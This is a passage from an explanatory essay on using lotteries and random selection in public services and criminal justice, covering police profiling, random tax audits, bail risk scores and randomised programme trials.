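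An agency that added a lottery would still have to explain the score, including which information it used and how this affected the person's chance. It would also have to explain how it carried out the draw. It could not point to a fact about the person that made them lose, because the draw would be random. To show that the draw was honest, it would need to keep a record that someone else could check. In Pittsburgh, the staff who ran the draw did not know who the patients were, and two of them watched to make sure that it followed the rules.

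### What an agency can tell the losers

Someone given a legal explanation may still ask why they should accept the result. Some philosophers think a good lottery lets the agency reply that the person could easily have won. That reply has to be true of the person as they are now, which rules out some methods that seem just as random.

If an agency gives priority to people born on even dates, someone born on the 7th has no chance of winning and will lose every time the agency uses the rule. Each applicant might seem to have an even chance before anyone checks the dates, because nobody chooses their date of birth, but the result is already fixed. In a draw held after people apply, a slightly different shuffle would have given the same person a place. Agencies that randomise by birthday or by an old case number may save a little effort, but they can't tell the people they turn away that they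 could have won, which is the best thing an agency could say to them.

The reply depends on the person having had a real chance, even a small one. A patient in Pittsburgh with one entry could truthfully be told that her name was in the draw and would be in the next one, but this would not be true for an applicant far below the cutoff in a partial lottery.

A lottery is also less convincing when claims are unequal. Someone with a risk of 0.8 who loses to someone with a risk of 0.2 may accept that the draw was honest and still ask why there was a draw at all. The agency might answer that it does not yet know whether the service works, or that the other applicant also had a claim. A Homebase family facing eviction could reasonably have asked which of these reasons applied to them. The city replied that its money would run out anyway, which explained why it had to refuse some families but not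 why it should choose them by lot.

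## Whether the argument extends to criminal justice

Police, courts and prisons distribute help as well as burdens. A prisoner may want drug treatment, and someone leaving jail may want a place on a job programme. When places run short, choosing who gets them is much like choosing between housing applicants, and the arguments for and against a lottery carry over. Wilder and Welle's test on the records of people leaving jail concerned such help. Detention, searches and tax audits are burdens, which people want to avoid.

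### Why a trial is not an allocation

Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries for many scarce goods but exclude criminal justice. They say a court should respect each defendant's procedural rights and try to establish whether the accusation is true. Defendants do not have competing claims, so the court should judge each one separately, and randomising the outcomes would be unfair. They also warn that officials who used their methods this way would wrong the people affected.

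The argument against extending randomisation to criminal justice depends on the absence of scarcity. Two patients cannot both receive the only kidney, but a judge whose two defendants have risks of 0.51 and 0.49 of missing court can release both or detain both, because releasing one does not prevent the judge from releasing the other.

This reason does not rule out every lottery connected with the justice system. People leaving prison do compete for places on a re-entry programme, so Jain and colleagues' own argument supports a lottery there. Searches and audits are harder to classify. Police cannot search every car and tax officials cannot audit every return, so they must choose among people, although nobody has a claim to be chosen.

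### How people respond to profiling

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues for random selection in policing in *Against Prediction* (2007). He objects to profiling, in which police search members of one group more often because they believe more of them offend. Some economists defend profiling because it raises the share of searches that find something. *Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi's review of the book, explains why Harcourt thinks this is the wrong measure. Policing is meant to reduce crime, and searching one group more often leaves fewer searches for everyone else, who then have less reason to fear getting caught.

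An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 10,000 drivers, 8,000 belong to a majority group and 2,000 to a minority, and police have time for 1,000 searches. When they search at random, 5 per cent of the majority and 8 per cent of the minority carry drugs. The police then move 400 searches from the majority to the minority. If each search deters 0.3 offences in the majority and 0.05 in the minority, the number of offences changes by

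400 × (0.3 − 0.05) = +100.

| | Random searches | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that find drugs | 56 of 1,000 | 68 of 1,000 |
| Drivers carrying drugs | 560 | 660 |
| Minority share of drivers carrying drugs | 29% | 21% |
| Minority share of people caught | 29% | 62% |

When police rank groups by risk to decide whom to search, they make the same mistake as an agency that assumes people at high risk always benefit most from its service. The risk here is a group's offending rate, and the effect of a search is the number of offences it deters. Searches chosen this way can succeed more often while more people carry drugs.

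The last two rows show another of Harcourt's concerns. Profiling makes the minority's share of people caught much larger than its share of offenders. If police treat their own arrest records as evidence of who offends, they may search the minority even more the following year. Harcourt calls this growing imbalance the ratchet effect.

Yoram Margalioth replies in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. He doubts the ratchet argument's assumptions that searches deter nobody and that police move towards the high-offending group gradually instead of targeting only that group from the start. Deterrence would limit how far the imbalance can grow. In the example, it has already brought the two groups' offending rates to 6.5 and 7 per cent, so police who followed success rates would soon stop moving searches. But the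 imbalance among the people caught would remain.

In *Targeting the Majority* (2006), Margalioth and Tomer Blumkin point out that marginal offenders, the people whom a little more policing would deter, need not belong to the group that offends most on average. They accept much of Harcourt's reasoning but suggest better targeting instead of random searches. Harcourt answers that nobody has the evidence such targeting would require.

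That lack of evidence also weakens his own argument. Shalizi concludes that there is no reason to think profiling reduces crime in any controversial case. But if nobody knows how each group responds, there is equally little reason to think it increases crime. Moskos, another reviewer, finds the claim that profiling increases crime more intriguing as theory than as practice.

*Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) tested the assumption that groups respond differently to policing. It examined New Jersey after a racial profiling scandal, when annual arrests of minorities for vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16 to 33 per cent. Vehicle theft rose in areas where minorities lived, but the study found no sign that minorities responded to policing differently from other people. If a 10 per cent increase in searches cuts offending by the same proportion in both groups, each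 search in the example deters more offences in the minority, because more of its members offend. Moving some searches to the minority would then reduce crime. The study covers only one kind of crime in detail, but it is evidence against Harcourt's prediction.

Police may still be able to stop profiling without finding less contraband. Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied traffic stops in Texas. Troopers there searched Black and Hispanic drivers more than twice as often as White drivers, but those searches were no more likely to find contraband. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that troopers could search all groups at the same rate, carry out as many searches as before and find more contraband. This supports equal search rates, which police could achieve while still choosing whom to search within each group.

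### Investigation and sentencing

Harcourt gives a more general argument in *Randomization in Criminal Justice* (Harcourt, Harel and colleagues, 2009), a debate with four other legal scholars. He thinks officials who run out of evidence and principles fall back on hunches and should use chance instead. He would choose tax audits by a lottery of social security numbers and let prosecutors draw lots for their annual priorities. More hesitantly, he suggests that judges draw each sentence at random from a range set by law. He would not use chance to decide whom to accuse, or draw sentences for murder and pickpocketing from the same range.

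Alon Harel objects that Harcourt needs a moral reason to prefer chance to custom or a popular vote, yet Harcourt says no such reasons are left. Harcourt replies that chance is what remains when officials refuse to impose their own preferences. But avoiding that imposition is itself a reason to choose chance, and it works better for some decisions than for others.

Alice Ristroph asks why a judge who cannot justify one sentence over another within a range should not impose the shortest. Harcourt calls this the most difficult challenge he faces. The objection is strong because a judge who gives one offender the minimum does not have to give another offender more, whereas a housing agency that is short of places has to turn someone away. Ken Levy adds that the state may punish someone only if it has a sufficiently strong justification, which a draw does not provide.

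Michael O'Hear thinks chance is much better suited to police investigations than to sentencing. Judges usually explain their sentences in public, and higher courts can review their reasons. Police decide quickly whom to stop and seldom have to explain their choices. A rule of stopping every twentieth car might therefore do more to prevent discrimination than detailed criteria that nobody can enforce.

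In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, Harcourt and Meares (2011) propose that courts set a minimum level of suspicion and that police choose at random whom to search among the people who meet it. American courts usually ask whether police had "individualized suspicion" of the person they searched. Harcourt and Meares reply that suspicion is a matter of degree and mostly attaches to traits that many people share, such as a bulge in a pocket.

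If 50 people met the minimum and police could search ten, each person would have a one in five chance of being searched. This resembles the research funders' lotteries among proposals above a minimum standard. It has the same weakness, since someone who barely meets the minimum is as likely to be searched as someone who is almost certainly carrying a weapon. Police could address this by searching the most obvious suspects directly and drawing lots among the others, but that would leave officers some discretion, which Harcourt and Meares want to restrict.

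### Outcomes that nobody observes

Randomisation can also reveal mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. A court finds out whether defendants will attend their hearings only by releasing them, and a tax office finds errors in a tax filing only by checking it. A model trained on these records therefore draws only on cases that officials chose, which may differ from the rest. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

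Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases the 50 who seem most settled in conversation. Ten of them miss court, so a model trained on the released defendants predicts that 20 per cent of people with that record will miss court. If 20 of the 50 detained defendants would also have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 30 per cent. If a court relied on the model and released all 100, 30 would miss court instead of the predicted 20.

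Errors in the other direction can last longer. If a court wrongly believes that everyone with a certain record will abscond, it detains them all and never sees evidence that it was wrong. *Against Prediction* describes a similar difficulty with police searches of drivers. Police pick likely offenders, so the success rate of their searches usually exceeds the rate of offending among all drivers. They can properly compare offending rates between groups only if they search at random.

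To correct the bail model, a court could randomly release some of the people it would otherwise detain. It would never need to detain anyone at random, because the model lacks information about what detained people would do if free. But those who lost the draw would stay in jail while others with equally strong cases went home, which Jain and colleagues consider unfair. The public would also bear the risk of the extra releases.

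Differences between judges can partly substitute for a new lottery. O'Hear notes that courts assign judges at random and that some are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter one would detain, which provides evidence about them but not about people whom every judge would detain.

### Random checks on tax returns

Chance is easier to use in tax audits, because a random audit is a limited burden and can expose errors that the usual method misses. The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has randomly selected about 15,000 returns a year for detailed examination through its National Research Program, although the number has been falling. The results train the model that helps choose other audits. They also help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, which one estimate put at $441 billion.

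In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had examined every return in this sample, the researchers could simulate any rule for selecting returns and know what the audits would have found. Each simulated year had a budget of 600 audits from more than 10,000 returns, and results arrived a year late.

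Their method predicts how much each audit would recover and converts each prediction into a chance of selection using a curve, which can be S-shaped like Wilder and Welle's. It groups returns with similar values and draws at random within each group. Since the IRS would know each return's chance, it could use the correction for unequal chances described earlier to estimate the average error across all returns.

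The table compares two settings of this method with three alternatives. Bias is how far the estimate was from the truth on average, and spread is its standard deviation across simulations. The last column shows audits that changed the tax due by less than $200.

| How the audits were chosen | Money recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits with almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
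| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted draw favouring revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted draw favouring precision | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave a badly biased estimate. A 16.4 per cent error in estimating a tax gap of $441 billion would be about $72 billion. The weighted draws almost eliminated the bias and recovered only 5 to 7 per cent less money, a difference that could be due to chance.

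The drawback of the weighted draw is that its estimate, though right on average, is typically off by a quarter, so it is not much use in any one year. When bias and spread are combined, the rule that added some random audits to the highest predictions came closest to the truth, because it used a model to estimate results for the returns it had not checked. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, since nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. Larger samples also favour the weighted draw, because with 15,000 audits instead of 600 its spread would fall to roughly a fifth of its former size, while a model's bias might not shrink at all.

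Harcourt proposes choosing every audit by lottery. In the simulation, entirely random audits recovered less than a third as much as the other methods, and more than half of them burdened people whose returns needed almost no change. But the simulation did not measure how audits affect later tax evasion, so it does not test his argument about deterrence.

Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2024) propose a similar check on criminal cases that end in a guilty plea. Courts would send a small random share of these cases to a jury trial, which could reveal irregularities in how police investigate and prosecutors charge. The plea agreement would cap the punishment, but some defendants would still go through a trial they had agreed to avoid.

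### Offering a job programme in Chicago

READI Chicago, the violence prevention programme mentioned earlier, allocated help at random. It offered men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evaluation of the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative*, most of the men had been involved with the justice system.

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 2,456 participants. The draw for offers took place after the algorithm and the outreach workers had made their referrals, so the control group also came from the group the programme wanted to reach. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months.

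Jain and colleagues' reason for excluding criminal justice does not apply here, because the draw decided who was offered work and therapy, not who was guilty or how long anyone spent in prison. Ravallion's objection does apply, because the draw left out men in obvious danger. The best answer is that nobody knew how well the programme worked or for whom. The trial allowed researchers to compare how men from the two referral sources responded, which they could not have done with risk scores alone.

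### Showing judges a score in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used chance to decide whether the judge at a bail hearing saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores, but not to decide who was detained. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that this procedure continued for 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

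The assessment rates a defendant's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime on six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. It does not use race or gender. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a fixed formula that combines the scores with other considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate. The formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without an upfront payment.

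Judges could follow, change or ignore the recommendation. They also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and the law required them to consider matters such as the defendant's ties to the community. Each defendant therefore still had an individual hearing, as Jain and colleagues require.

Chance could still affect a defendant's liberty indirectly. Suppose seeing the score would lead a judge to demand cash bail in five of every 100 cases that would otherwise get a signature bond. Those five defendants would have to find the money or not depending on their case number. This is easier to defend than a lottery for detention, because a judge has considered the evidence either way and nobody yet knows which procedure produces better decisions. Courts already accept a similar role for chance when they assign judges at random. The defence would weaken if evidence showed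 that the scores clearly improved or worsened decisions.

Randomising whether judges see the score shows how it changes their decisions, but it does not remove the selective-labels problem. When *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* used the Dane County data to simulate different decisions, it could simulate outcomes only for people whom judges had originally released.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone. The last comparison is the hardest because using the score alone would mean releasing some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released.
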